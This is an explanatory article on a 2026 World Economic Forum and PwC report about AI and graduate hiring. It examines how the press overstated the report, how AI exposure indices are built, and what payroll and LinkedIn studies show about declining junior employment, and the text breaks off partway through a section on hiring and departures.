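# The WEF and PwC warning that AI is cutting graduate hiring

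## What the World Economic Forum and PwC said

In June 2026, the World Economic Forum and PwC published a joint report on how artificial intelligence is changing entry-level work. Two weeks later, a news article summarized the report as a warning that AI is reducing graduate hiring and that companies may run short of leaders and specialists as a result. The predicted shortage concerns the talent pipeline, the flow of people from junior jobs through training and promotion into specialist and leadership jobs. A company that hires fewer trainees saves their wages immediately, but it discovers any resulting shortage of experienced staff only years later.

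The Forum and PwC stand behind some parts of this warning much more firmly than others, and one part is hardly theirs at all.

### The two publishers

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss foundation funded mainly by fees from large companies. It is best known for its meeting of business and political leaders in Davos each January. It also holds a meeting in China each summer, called Summer Davos. PwC is one of the Big Four accounting networks and sells auditing, tax and consulting services worldwide.

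PwC has a stake in the subject because it sells advice on it and recruits many graduates. In *How AI is changing early careers*, PwC's global workforce leader, Peter Brown (2026), invites organisations that want to "future-proof early careers" to contact his team. Fortune (2025) reported that PwC's UK firm alone planned 1,300 entry-level hires in 2025, down from 1,500 the year before.

The report came out of a joint initiative on career pathways, so the Forum was not an outside check on PwC's work. PwC's *World Economic Forum* page lists the initiative beside another joint project on how companies use generative AI. At least one person had roles at both organisations. Oliver Humphries is a manager in PwC's UK workforce analytics team and a project fellow at the Forum, and he has written about the report under both titles. These ties do not make the findings wrong, but PwC sells help with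 redesigning early careers, which is the main thing the report advises employers to do, so the advice deserves a more sceptical reading than the data.

### From Davos to the July headline

The project's first product was a short executive briefing, which the partners launched at Davos in January 2026. It covered how entry-level workers see AI, and their views were fairly positive. Brown reported that 47% of the workers surveyed were curious about AI's effect on their work, 38% were excited and 29% were worried (the shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently pick several feelings). But business leaders and workers differed over how safe jobs would be in the next three years, and older entry-level workers used AI much less than younger ones. In February Brown promised a full report for June, with case studies and recommendations.

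That report is the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work* (2026), published on 22 June, just before Summer Davos opened in Dalian. A week earlier, PwC had published a separate study of more than a billion job adverts, described in *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026). The two are easy to mix up because Brown speaks for both and moves between their numbers in a single answer.

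Early coverage of the joint report was restrained. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, led its dispatch from Dalian, *Summer Davos weighs future of work as AI redraws career map* (2026), with changing skills and career paths. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* (2026), published on 6 July, was sharper. The outlet's one-line description for search engines and social media begins "AI is reducing graduate hiring" and attributes the whole statement to the Forum and PwC.

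Later in July, the World Economic Forum released an episode of its podcast *Meet the Leader* about the report. Forum interviewer Kateryna Gordiychuk had spoken to Brown, one of the report's co-authors, in Dalian in June. The host, Linda Lacina, told listeners that Brown would explain why some of the direst headlines about new workers "aren't really taking shape". Within about a month of the report's publication, Brown was therefore playing down the press's reading of it, or a very similar one.

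### The evidence behind the report

*AI and the future of entry-level work* (Humphries, Brown and Plasschaert, 2026) uses evidence from global data, interviews with senior leaders, and a survey of more than 9,000 entry-level workers in 48 countries. Brown gave the exact number, 9,394, in a February summary of the January briefing. For that briefing, the partners also drew on discussions with more than 200 leaders and experts.

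Labour-market data can show whether hiring has slowed, but not why without much further work. Interviews show what particular employers intend, or what they are willing to tell the Forum or PwC. Brown had announced in February that the report would show how "leading organisations" were adapting, and employers picked as good examples will not represent employers at large. The survey covers people doing the work but not those who applied for it and didn't get it, whom a fall in hiring hurts most.

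The findings also cover different populations, so they can't all be read as facts about graduates. The headline statistic that 37% of young workers are in occupations with medium to high exposure to AI covers young people worldwide, most of whom have never been on a graduate scheme. The survey covers people of any age in entry-level jobs. The employment figure in the first sentence of the IBTimes UK article covers Americans aged 22 to 25.

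### The four dimensions

The Forum and PwC organize the report as a framework with four dimensions: job access, job design, talent pipelines and education system alignment. The framework is mostly meant to help employers, universities and ministries sort problems, see where they are most strained and then decide what to do.

**Job access** concerns whether people can still get hired. The report's first finding falls under this heading and is the most important passage for judging the July coverage. The Forum and PwC write that hiring slowdowns are evident but that "AI's role remains contested". They accept that employers in some places are hiring fewer beginners, but they don't name AI as the established cause. Brown took the same position in his podcast interview, listing geopolitical tension, economic pressure, supply chains and demography among the other forces affecting work.

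Other speakers in Dalian took a similar view. Xinhua reported that the Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work, said AI was not so far having a major impact on the labour market as a whole. His remark counts against a general collapse in jobs, but it doesn't rule out a narrower fall among the young. Beginners in a handful of occupations make up a small part of any workforce, so their hiring could fall a long way without changing the national total much.

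**Job design** concerns the work in the remaining jobs. According to Brown, employers break jobs into tasks and find that AI can do the repetitive mental work, which makes up a lot of beginners' jobs. The work left over calls for judgement, problem solving and dealing with people. The report's main figure here is that entry-level occupations in the most AI-exposed quarter show about 2.2 times the net skill change of those in the least exposed quarter.

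PwC calculates net skill change by taking the change in how often each skill appears in an occupation's job adverts, ignoring whether it is up or down, and adding the results together. In an invented example, if data entry drops from 40% of adverts to 30% and client communication rises from 20% to 35%, the changes of 10 and 15 points add up to 25. "Total" would be a better word than "net", because increases and decreases don't cancel out. A score 2.2 times as high therefore means that employers changed the skills in their adverts for exposed junior jobs much more. The score doesn't measure how many such jobs there were, so an occupation could score high while its hiring boomed.

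Job redesign is also the remedy the Forum promotes most. In a companion article, the personnel chief of the staffing company Randstad and a manager at the Forum describe entry-level career pathways as "under strain" and present redesign as employers' main tool (Beatove Moreale and Leliaert, 2026).

**Talent pipelines** are the source of the warning about future leaders. Humphries and colleagues define this dimension as the question of how organisations go on building future managers, specialists and leaders. Beginners used to learn judgement by doing the routine work and watching more experienced people do the rest. The worry is that if AI takes over the routine work, beginners may lose those lessons, even at a company that hires as many of them as before. Brown asked in the podcast how employers could recreate those experiences so that they would still have leaders coming through "in five,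 seven, 10 years' time".

This forecast is conditional. For *AI and entry-level jobs*, a Forum article about the report, Humphries asked experts what the most serious risk would be if companies chose to eliminate a significant share of their entry-level jobs in favour of AI. A dean at New York University said it would be a "succession crisis". The experts were describing what would follow from such cuts, so their answers are not evidence that companies are making them or that AI is the reason. There could hardly be direct evidence of the shortage yet, because generative AI came into wide use only in late 2022, and someone who missed out on a first job in 2023 would not normally be running a department by 2026.

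**Education system alignment** is about whether schools and universities teach what employers now want. In the podcast, Gordiychuk told Brown that 81% of the employers surveyed for the report said they prioritised applied experience, while 34% said they prioritised degrees, and asked whether this left graduates in a catch-22. Brown called it "an understandable dilemma" and acknowledged that getting the required experience can look quite hard from outside. He proposed offering more routes in, including apprenticeships, and getting businesses, teachers and governments to plan them together. That is sensible, but it leaves open who would pay for the experience. Experience requirements also affect "access", because an employer can keep every entry-level vacancy open and still shut beginners out by asking for things they could only have learned in a previous job.

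### What the surveyed workers reported

The June report's survey data came from the 9,394 entry-level employees in PwC's 2025 *Hopes and Fears* survey, which Brown says covered some 55,000 workers. The report's account of how workers feel is therefore about a year old, a long time in this field, and the January briefing had already used the same answers.

In the summary by Humphries and colleagues, 45% of entry-level workers report spending more time working because of AI. AI could still be doing beginners' work for them if employers raised the workload of the juniors they kept, or if fewer juniors now share the same work. The extra time could also go to learning the tools or checking their output. Frey gave a reason in Dalian to expect more checking, arguing that verification gets harder as AI gets better. The percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and it measures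 what workers believe about their hours and the cause, not the hours themselves.

The second result is that 28% of entry-level workers think half or fewer of their current skills will still be relevant in three years. Brown's February summary gave the figure as "just over 1 in 4", which seems to be the same answer to the same question. The result could be read as a sign of alarm, though most respondents did not give that answer. It is a poor predictor of which skills will stay relevant, because people in their first jobs have little basis for guessing what those jobs will need in three years. It does show what many young employees expect, and this could matter if it discourages them from investing in a trade.

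In Dalian, Ben Chua, who heads YouthTechSG, a youth-led technology community in Singapore, told Xinhua that many young people are anxious about how they will enter the workforce once AI takes over the basic tasks that used to prepare juniors for senior roles. His evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from someone closer to the people the survey left out.

### The headline against the text

In the July article, the reporter Dani Oh opened by claiming that AI is "already cutting into" entry-level roles. She supported this with a figure she attributed to the joint report, a 16% fall since late 2022 in the employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. The headline said AI was "wiping out" such jobs. The text that IBTimes UK attached to its share buttons went further, saying the Forum had warned that AI was erasing them "faster than expected".

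The Forum and PwC state as fact that many young workers are in occupations whose tasks overlap with what AI can do, that skill requirements are changing faster in the exposed entry-level jobs, and that hiring has slowed. In PwC's announcement of its job-advert study, Brown also states that AI is removing some of the routine work that used to serve as an apprenticeship. The Forum and PwC present the shortage of future leaders and specialists as a risk, which employers can avoid by acting now. The July description is fair on this point, since companies are "at risk" there too.

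The press added the causal claim that "AI is reducing graduate hiring" and attributed it to the Forum and PwC, which had both called AI's role in the slowdown contested. "Wiping out" implies a scale of loss that PwC's count of job adverts does not support. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that early-career adverts rose from 7.3 million in 2018 to about 11 million in 2025, though not every advert leads to a hire. "Faster than expected" implies an earlier forecast, but neither the Forum's publication page nor PwC's summary contains one. The word "graduate" narrows the subject, because many entry-level jobs don't require a degree.

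The 16% figure, which comes from researchers at Stanford University, also lost a qualifier as it was repeated. HSJ Chronicle's *It's time to address the looming crisis in entry-level work* correctly calls it a relative decline, meaning a fall measured against a comparison group. "Down 16%" suggests that one job in six has gone, but a relative decline can occur even while the number of jobs grows.

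In fairness to Oh, the Forum and PwC had provided most of the basis for this interpretation. The report's subtitle refers to the need to "safeguard" early careers, which implies a threat, and the Forum's publication page describes AI's effect on hiring as most visible at entry level. In March, the World Economic Forum (2026) had also hosted an opinion article claiming that US entry-level postings had dropped 35%, largely because of AI, and citing the workforce data company Revelio Labs. The June report avoids that causal claim. The Forum publishes such articles as the views of their writers alone, but a journalist searching its website could easily miss the distinction.

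Brown's corrective also has weaknesses. He told the podcast that his "positive message" from the interviews was that in many cases employers are increasing their entry-level hiring, but in his next sentence he reduced this to "a couple of organizations". One is hiring 25% more juniors because it reasons that without them it would have no leaders in five or ten years. Another, a large technology company, still teaches its new coders to program without AI first, because it wants them to be able to judge what the machine produces. These cases prove that an employer can adopt AI and keep hiring beginners, but they are too few, and too carefully chosen, to show what employers in general are doing. Brown also calls it a misconception that AI "automatically" means job loss, but hardly anyone who worries about junior hiring thinks the loss is automatic.

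By September the Forum's emphasis had changed. Its monthly roundup *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026), which Humphries co-wrote, reports that young workers face a narrower path into employment because entry-level roles have become more demanding. It also gives a cause that has little to do with automating junior tasks. AI makes job applications so easy to produce that employers struggle to tell them apart, and some are going back to personal referrals. A graduate without contacts could therefore lose out even at a company that has not cut any jobs.

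The July article is weakest where it moves from the 16% to the 37% of young workers with medium or high exposure, because the second number then looks like a count of the jobs that will be lost next. Exposure describes how far an occupation's tasks or abilities overlap with what AI can do, and a highly exposed occupation can still add staff.

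## How exposure to AI is measured

To count young workers in exposed occupations, researchers first need an exposure score for every occupation. Some base the score on the abilities a job needs, such as deductive reasoning, as PwC does in its own index. Others, including the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, base it on the tasks people do in the job.

### PwC's score for lawyers

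PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), the study of a billion job adverts, describes its method in an appendix. The method updates an index by Edward Felten and colleagues that reflected AI as it stood in 2018–19. It uses O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by 52 abilities and records how important each ability is to the occupation and what level the work demands. Lawyers, for example, depend most on oral expression, written comprehension and deductive reasoning.

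PwC's specialists then rate how well 10 kinds of AI application can perform each of the 52 abilities. These 520 ratings don't refer to any occupation. Combining the 10 ratings for an ability gives that ability's exposure, and a weighted average over abilities gives the occupation's raw score:

raw score = sum of (ability exposure × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

PwC's raw score for a job is the average exposure of the abilities it needs, with each ability weighted by its importance times its level. In a hypothetical job that needs only two abilities, reading has an exposure of 8, an importance of 5 and a level of 4, while manual dexterity has 2 for all three. The weights are therefore 20 and 4, and the raw score is (20 × 8 + 4 × 2) ÷ 24 = 7. PwC then rescales the raw scores of all occupations to run from 0 to 1, which turns the score for lawyers from 6.85 into 0.974.

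The rescaling presumably puts the least exposed occupation at 0 and the most exposed at 1, so a score of 0.974 only places lawyers near the top of the list. It does not mean that AI can do 97.4% of a lawyer's work. The score also applies to the whole occupation, so a newly qualified lawyer and a senior partner both get 0.974. This is a serious limitation because the warning about future leaders depends on AI being better at the junior lawyer's work than at the partner's, which this kind of index can't test.

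The ratings are human judgements. Felten and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people recruited online for the original index, 200 for each AI application, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). PwC replaced these respondents with members of its own data and AI team, who should know the systems better but work for a firm that sells AI services.

### Scoring tasks instead

The most widely used task scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, led by a team at OpenAI. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Most later studies use the version in which GPT-4 rated the tasks. A task scores 1 if the model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need additional software or the ability to process images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average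 of its task scores.

Giving half credit to tasks that need extra software or vision is a convention, and the number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on it. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 overall. They found 36.2 million with half credit, 5.5 million with no credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice is about how much credit to give today for software that nobody has built yet.

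### Why 37% and 6.1% can both be right

Worldwide, 37% of young workers have "medium to high" exposure to AI, and Humphries reports that the share rises to about three in four in some regions. The Forum and PwC present the 37% figure on their websites without the index behind it or the score at which "medium" begins, so readers there can't tell how close most of these workers are to that cutoff.

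Xinhua reported that exposure was highest in financial services and in information and communication. PwC gives mining and waste treatment as examples of low-exposure sectors in its industry index, and chefs, construction workers and mechanics as examples of low-exposure jobs. In the same study, 26% of advertised jobs have low exposure and the other 74% have higher exposure. That 74% is close to the "three in four" for some regions and twice the worldwide 37%. The adverts come disproportionately from rich countries (about 41% are from the United States alone), where more people work in offices.

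The ILO's recent figure is far lower. Its August 2026 report on youth employment estimated that 6.1% of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 were in the categories most exposed to AI, mainly clerical and administrative work (Kanth, 2026, in *ILO*). If a tenth of those jobs disappeared, 5.6 million young people would have to find other work, so the 6.1% represents about 56 million jobs. The share was 14.3% in high-income countries and 0.9% in low-income ones (Altiorem, *Global employment trends for youth 2026*, 2026).

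The ILO has its own index, built by Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues. According to *Generative AI and jobs*, they surveyed 1,640 workers about how far AI could automate a sample of tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, and compared the answers with the views of a small group of international experts. Each task has a score from 0 to 1, and an occupation's category depends on the average and spread of its task scores. eTrade for all describes the top category, Gradient 4, as occupations where most current tasks have a high potential for automation and the scores vary little. Below it are three more gradients, then "minimal exposure" and "not exposed".

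The share of workers counted as exposed depends on the cut-off. Párraga Pérez (2025) reports in *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* that about 25% of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category. Figures cited by Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Exposure Scores* show the same effect for the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

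| Scores | Workers counted | Cut-off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum and PwC | Young workers, worldwide | Medium or high exposure | 37% |
| ILO | Aged 15 to 29, worldwide | Most exposed categories | 6.1% |
| ILO | All ages, worldwide | Any exposure | about 25% |
| ILO | All ages, worldwide | Highest category | 3.3% |
| *GPTs are GPTs* | US workforce | At least 10% of tasks exposed | 80% |
| *GPTs are GPTs* | US workforce | At least 50% of tasks exposed | 19% |

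The Forum's share, 37%, is about six times the ILO's 6.1% for young people. Moving the cut-off within the ILO's index changes the share more than sevenfold, so the threshold alone could account for the whole gap. The age groups and underlying scores may also differ, so the threshold probably isn't the only cause. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a young office worker may well count towards the 37% if AI could do some of her tasks, but counts towards the 6.1% only if it could do most of them.

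The indices can agree closely where the cut-off matters less. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.954 between countries' exposure on the ILO's scores and on those from *GPTs are GPTs*. Exposure measures agree less about individual occupations. According to Lund and colleagues, Morgan Frank and colleagues compared a decade of these measures and found that the scores were only weakly correlated and sometimes pointed in opposite directions, though some of the measures predate large language models.

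A low exposure score does not guarantee safety. According to UN News (2025), the ILO cautioned that even small-scale automation could destabilise vulnerable sectors where few people have digital access or labour protections are weak.

### Skills in job adverts

PwC took its measure of how much the skills in adverts have changed, net skill change, from the Harvard economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray:

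net skill change = sum over all skills of | later share of adverts − earlier share of adverts |

In PwC's example, an occupation has 100 job adverts in each of two years. Mentions of skill A rise from 50 to 65, and mentions of skill B fall from 30 to 25. The formula adds the absolute changes in mentions per advert, so the net skill change is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

The joint report gives a ratio of about 2.2 between the most and least exposed quarters of entry-level occupations. PwC's advert study gives the same ratio for jobs at all levels between 2019 and 2025, so the ratio by itself gives no sign that AI is changing beginners' jobs more than anyone else's. The ratio compares how much has changed and doesn't show what has changed in junior adverts, including the "seniorised" roles that ask beginners for experienced workers' skills.

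The timing is fairly consistent with an effect of AI. For all jobs, PwC found that skill change since 2019 was 25% higher in the most exposed quarter than in the least exposed by 2023, 66% higher by 2024 and 116% higher by 2025, as generative AI was spreading through workplaces. However, exposed occupations include many office and computing jobs, whose adverts may list more skills, and each listed skill can add to the measured change. Demand for particular software skills also rises and falls with or without AI.

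### Exposure and actual use

An exposure score doesn't measure whether anyone uses AI for the work, whether AI replaces workers or helps them, or whether employers hire fewer people as a result. PwC warns that a higher score "does not imply job loss or automation", and its examples show that exposure can affect jobs in different ways. AI that screens CVs leaves recruiters with harder work such as negotiating contracts, while AI that manages inventory leaves clerks moving stock around the warehouse. Hiring could rise or fall, because a firm whose staff become more productive may need fewer of them, or may win enough new business to need more. Studies that link AI to falling junior employment use exposure scores to sort occupations, and need other data to measure the effect on jobs.

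Measures of observed use come closer to answering the first two questions. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, matched records of Claude use to O*NET tasks. Their measure gives more weight to use where people hand a task over to Claude than to use where they work through it with Claude. Actual use was far below possible use. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement* reports that exposure for computer and mathematical occupations was 94% in theory and 33% in observed use.

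These measures have limits too. A lawyer's use of a specialist legal product doesn't appear in Claude's records, so low observed use doesn't mean that AI can't help her. Chat records also make AI use look more concentrated in a few tasks than it is. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites survey data in which the top 5% of tasks make up 19% of generative AI use, compared with 57% in chat data. The mix of users also changes. When a company launches a coding product, for instance, a rise in measured use among programmers may partly reflect the new users it attracts.

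Anthropic's measure isn't fully independent of the theoretical scores either. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in the Claude data and GPT-4 rated it feasible in 2023. A task that GPT-4 rated infeasible then scores zero, however often people now use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that such a hybrid score can't serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

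### How scores age

Researchers were still using the 2023 scores in employment studies in 2026, although AI systems had improved greatly. Updating the scores by asking newer models the same questions gives very different results depending on the model. Lund and colleagues describe a replication by Yin and colleagues, who gave the original instructions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. The scores differed most for supervisory roles and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

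Mouchel and colleagues found that whether better AI raised exposure scores depended on how they asked for the ratings. They had seven openly available models rate the tasks under an updated definition, and the average score was a third higher than GPT-4's in 2023. When they also supplied recent news and research, a description of working conditions, and instructions to break each task into parts, the same models' average was about a tenth lower than GPT-4's.

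Most of that drop came from tasks that would need extra software or vision. GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in this group, while the seven models put only 12% to 24% there, although most of them rated more tasks than GPT-4 had as doable by AI alone. In a version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted to match Claude use, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. A study could therefore treat court reporting as one of the most exposed jobs in the economy or as a fairly safe one, depending on which scores it used.

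The updated definition assumed an AI assistant without access to a company's internal systems. As employers connect AI agents to those systems, tasks will move from half credit to full credit, and these scores will also go out of date. But an older score may describe a past hiring decision better than a newer one. An employer that cut its graduate intake in 2023 was reacting to the AI of 2023, or to what it expected to come next.

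## Studies that link the fall in junior hiring to AI

An employer can cut junior jobs without dismissing anyone. If an accounting team has ten juniors and each moves up or leaves after two years, it has to hire five a year to keep ten. If it hires only three a year, it will have eight juniors after one year and six after two.

An employer with fewer junior staff might have frozen recruitment, left posts empty when people moved on, or decided that each manager needs fewer juniors now that AI does the first drafts. None of this shows up in layoff figures. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, note that restricting recruitment can protect a company's existing staff at the expense of people outside it, whereas dismissals hit those already employed. To distinguish reduced hiring from dismissals, researchers have to count the people joining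 and leaving, by age and type of job.

### The payroll study behind the 16%

The 16% figure in July's news coverage comes from a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised the paper under the same title and extended the data to June 2026.

Both versions use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the US. The main sample follows the same companies from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. In the 2025 version, at least 250,000 of them were aged 22 to 25, while the government's monthly household survey reached only about 50,000 employed people of all ages. The researchers divide workers into six age bands and sort occupations into five groups by exposure, using the half-credit scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

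This relative decline is much larger than the fall in headcount, which was 6% among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations between late 2022 and September 2025. A company might start with 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If the exposed group shrinks to 94 and the other group grows to 112, the exposed group has fallen 16% relative to the other (94 ÷ 112 = 0.84), although it has lost only six jobs. The relative decline would also be 16% if both groups had grown, the exposed group to 105 and the other to 125.

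To estimate the 16% fall, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same company in the same month, so problems affecting the whole company cancel out. If a retailer cuts every kind of young worker by a fifth because sales are poor, those cuts don't add to the 16%. But this comparison can't remove the effect of something other than AI that mainly hits exposed jobs.

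The first version of the study, from August 2025, gave 13%, using the same kind of estimate but with data to July 2025 instead of September. The 19% in the August 2026 version isn't comparable with the earlier figures, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with plain headcounts. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. That leaves their employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). On that measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points since then, not the six points between 13% and 19%.

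The company-adjusted estimate has become less certain. For the revision, the researchers improved how they match jobs to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. Under the first version's sample rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations is now about 5%, less than half its original size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the next fifth it is still about 12%. Looser rules give about 7% and 11%, both statistically significant. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused. They no longer lead with company-adjusted estimates such as the 16%.

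The rest of the payroll evidence is consistent with a gradual slowdown in hiring. Hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022, for all ages. Among young workers, departure rates fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between them came from hiring. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew about 10% over the same period. Job losses among the young are largest in occupations where users of Claude mostly delegate whole tasks to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar pattern where users mostly work through the task with it, though the second result is less clear in newer usage data. This is probably the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason for a general slump to hit those occupations hardest.

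### How far the payroll evidence holds up

Education is the most awkward problem for the study. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything that hurt graduate jobs in general would look like an effect of AI. Without any controls, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap is 9 points. They reply that AI may affect employment through education, since language models are good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. In that case the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. They also find the gap among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which a slump confined to graduates wouldn't explain. They conclude that the two numbers mark the ends of a range, which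 is uncomfortably wide for a claim about graduate hiring.

Jobs exposed to AI were already declining relative to other jobs before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as their pandemic boom unwound. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that by then the exposed jobs were back at roughly their 2018–2019 relative position, where a simple unwinding should have stopped. They then fell about 17 points further relative to other jobs.

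Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll sample. In the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, it was only about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and furthest apart for education, health and public administration. The researchers suggest that changes in the survey's population weights explain some of the difference, and they acknowledge that young workers may have moved to employers outside the ADP sample. The 19% figure therefore looks credible for the kind of offices that run graduate schemes, but not for the country as a whole.

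Another objection is that a slowdown in hiring at every employer will shrink the youngest age band first, with or without AI. Workers leave the 22–25 band when they turn 26, and the band depends heavily on new hires to replace them, whereas older bands also gain people who already have jobs as they age. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which newcomers are often the first to suffer because they depend on new vacancies. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes most of the deterioration among people aged 18 to 24 to the fall in job openings.

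This explains why young workers in general are struggling, but the payroll study compares young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in other jobs. To explain that gap, the objection must add that people tend to enter exposed jobs later, often after a degree. Suppose exposed jobs and other jobs each have 400 workers aged 22 to 25, and 100 in each group turn 26 every year. Employers have to recruit all 100 replacements for the exposed jobs, but only 50 for the other jobs, because the other 50 are 21-year-olds already on the payroll who turn 22. If hiring then falls by a fifth everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI, the exposed jobs end the year with 380 young workers and the other jobs with 390.

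Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which workers age out of the band has barely changed. That does little to answer the objection, which applies even if the rate is constant. Their better answer is that a similar split appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where entry patterns are more alike. They also report that companies cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than the band's normal turnover would explain. So ageing out is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could easily be part of it.

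### Companies that adopted AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to identify which companies actually use AI. They combined LinkedIn profiles with job adverts, both from the data company Revelio Labs. The version summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) covered nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 companies. The May 2026 revision covers 65 million workers at about 281,000 companies.

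They searched almost 199 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found about 603,000 that matched. They then used a language model to pick out about 132,000 adverts for "GenAI integrators", people whose job would be to build generative AI into a company's work. Any company that had posted at least one such advert counted as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters made up under 4% of the companies but 16% of the employment. As a check, the economists looked at how workers describe their jobs on LinkedIn and found that mentions of generative AI rose much faster at adopters after 2022.

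Junior employment at AI adopters and other companies moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, by about 9% relative to the other companies after six quarters. Senior employment showed no similar drop. Comparing junior with senior employment within the same company also gives a relative fall of about 9%. "Junior" here means the bottom two of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which an algorithm assigns from job titles, work history and age, so it does not exactly match "entry-level".

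The decline came from reduced hiring. Relative to other companies, adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter from 2023, while about one fewer left. Promotions rose very slightly. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the hiring change as a drop of about 80%, but they divide by five junior hires a quarter, which appears to be the average for all companies. Adopters are much larger. They made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the cut was probably closer to 25% of their junior hiring. That also fits the 9% decline better, since a net loss of three juniors a quarter comes to about 18 in six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

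The result seems to clash with experiments in which AI helps inexperienced workers most. One might expect companies to want more juniors if AI makes them more productive. The economists explain it by splitting the change in demand into parts:

change in junior labour = − work AI takes over + change in labour needed for the remaining junior tasks + work juniors take over from seniors

The first part reduces junior employment. The second usually does too if the company's output stays the same. For example, a law firm that reviews contracts twice as fast needs fewer people to review the same number. Only the third part works in juniors' favour. In a sample of adverts from 1,000 companies, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' junior adverts but not in their senior ones, though the result for juniors alone is only marginally significant. The economists found no sign that senior tasks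 were moving down to juniors. However, their model leaves out growth, and a company that wins more business thanks to AI could need more juniors.

Companies that adopted AI are about five times as large as the others, employ a larger share of senior staff and are more often in technology or professional services, so something other than AI may have reduced their junior hiring in 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that their comparison within companies also accounts for industry-wide trends affecting juniors, and that junior employment at adopters was not diverging from that of other companies beforehand. The adopters also don't seem to have turned to AI because they couldn't find juniors, since their job adverts fell as well.

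The timing is harder to explain, because the drop begins in the first quarter of 2023, weeks after most people had first heard of ChatGPT, and the "adopters" at that point include companies that didn't advertise for an integrator until 2024 or 2025. The economists partly address this by tracking each company from the date of its first integrator advert. Junior employment then starts falling about two quarters after the advert and is 8% lower after eight quarters. For the early drop, they suggest that employers expected AI to take over junior work and so cut recruitment in advance, since hiring slowly is cheaper than dismissing people later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, which is consistent with this explanation, but the economists say they can't test it directly. If it is right, some of the 9% reflects what managers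 believed about AI rather than what it could do, and hiring could recover where they were wrong.

The 9% can't be applied to the whole economy either. An adopter may turn away a graduate who then finds a job at one of the other 96% of companies, and the comparison would count that person twice, as a loss for adopters and a gain for the rest. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because many companies use AI without advertising for someone to integrate it. The comparison group includes those companies, which makes the difference look smaller than it is.

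### Hiring, departures and earlier recessions

Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in two public sources. One is a set of government figures on employment, hires and departures by industry and state. The researchers compared people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in the rest. By the end of 2025, young employment in the exposed industries was about 13% lower than in 2021–22, and in other industries it was about 9% higher. After subtracting the same comparison for the older group, they get a relative decline of about 16%. (That it matches the Stanford figure is a coincidence, as the method and the data are both different.)

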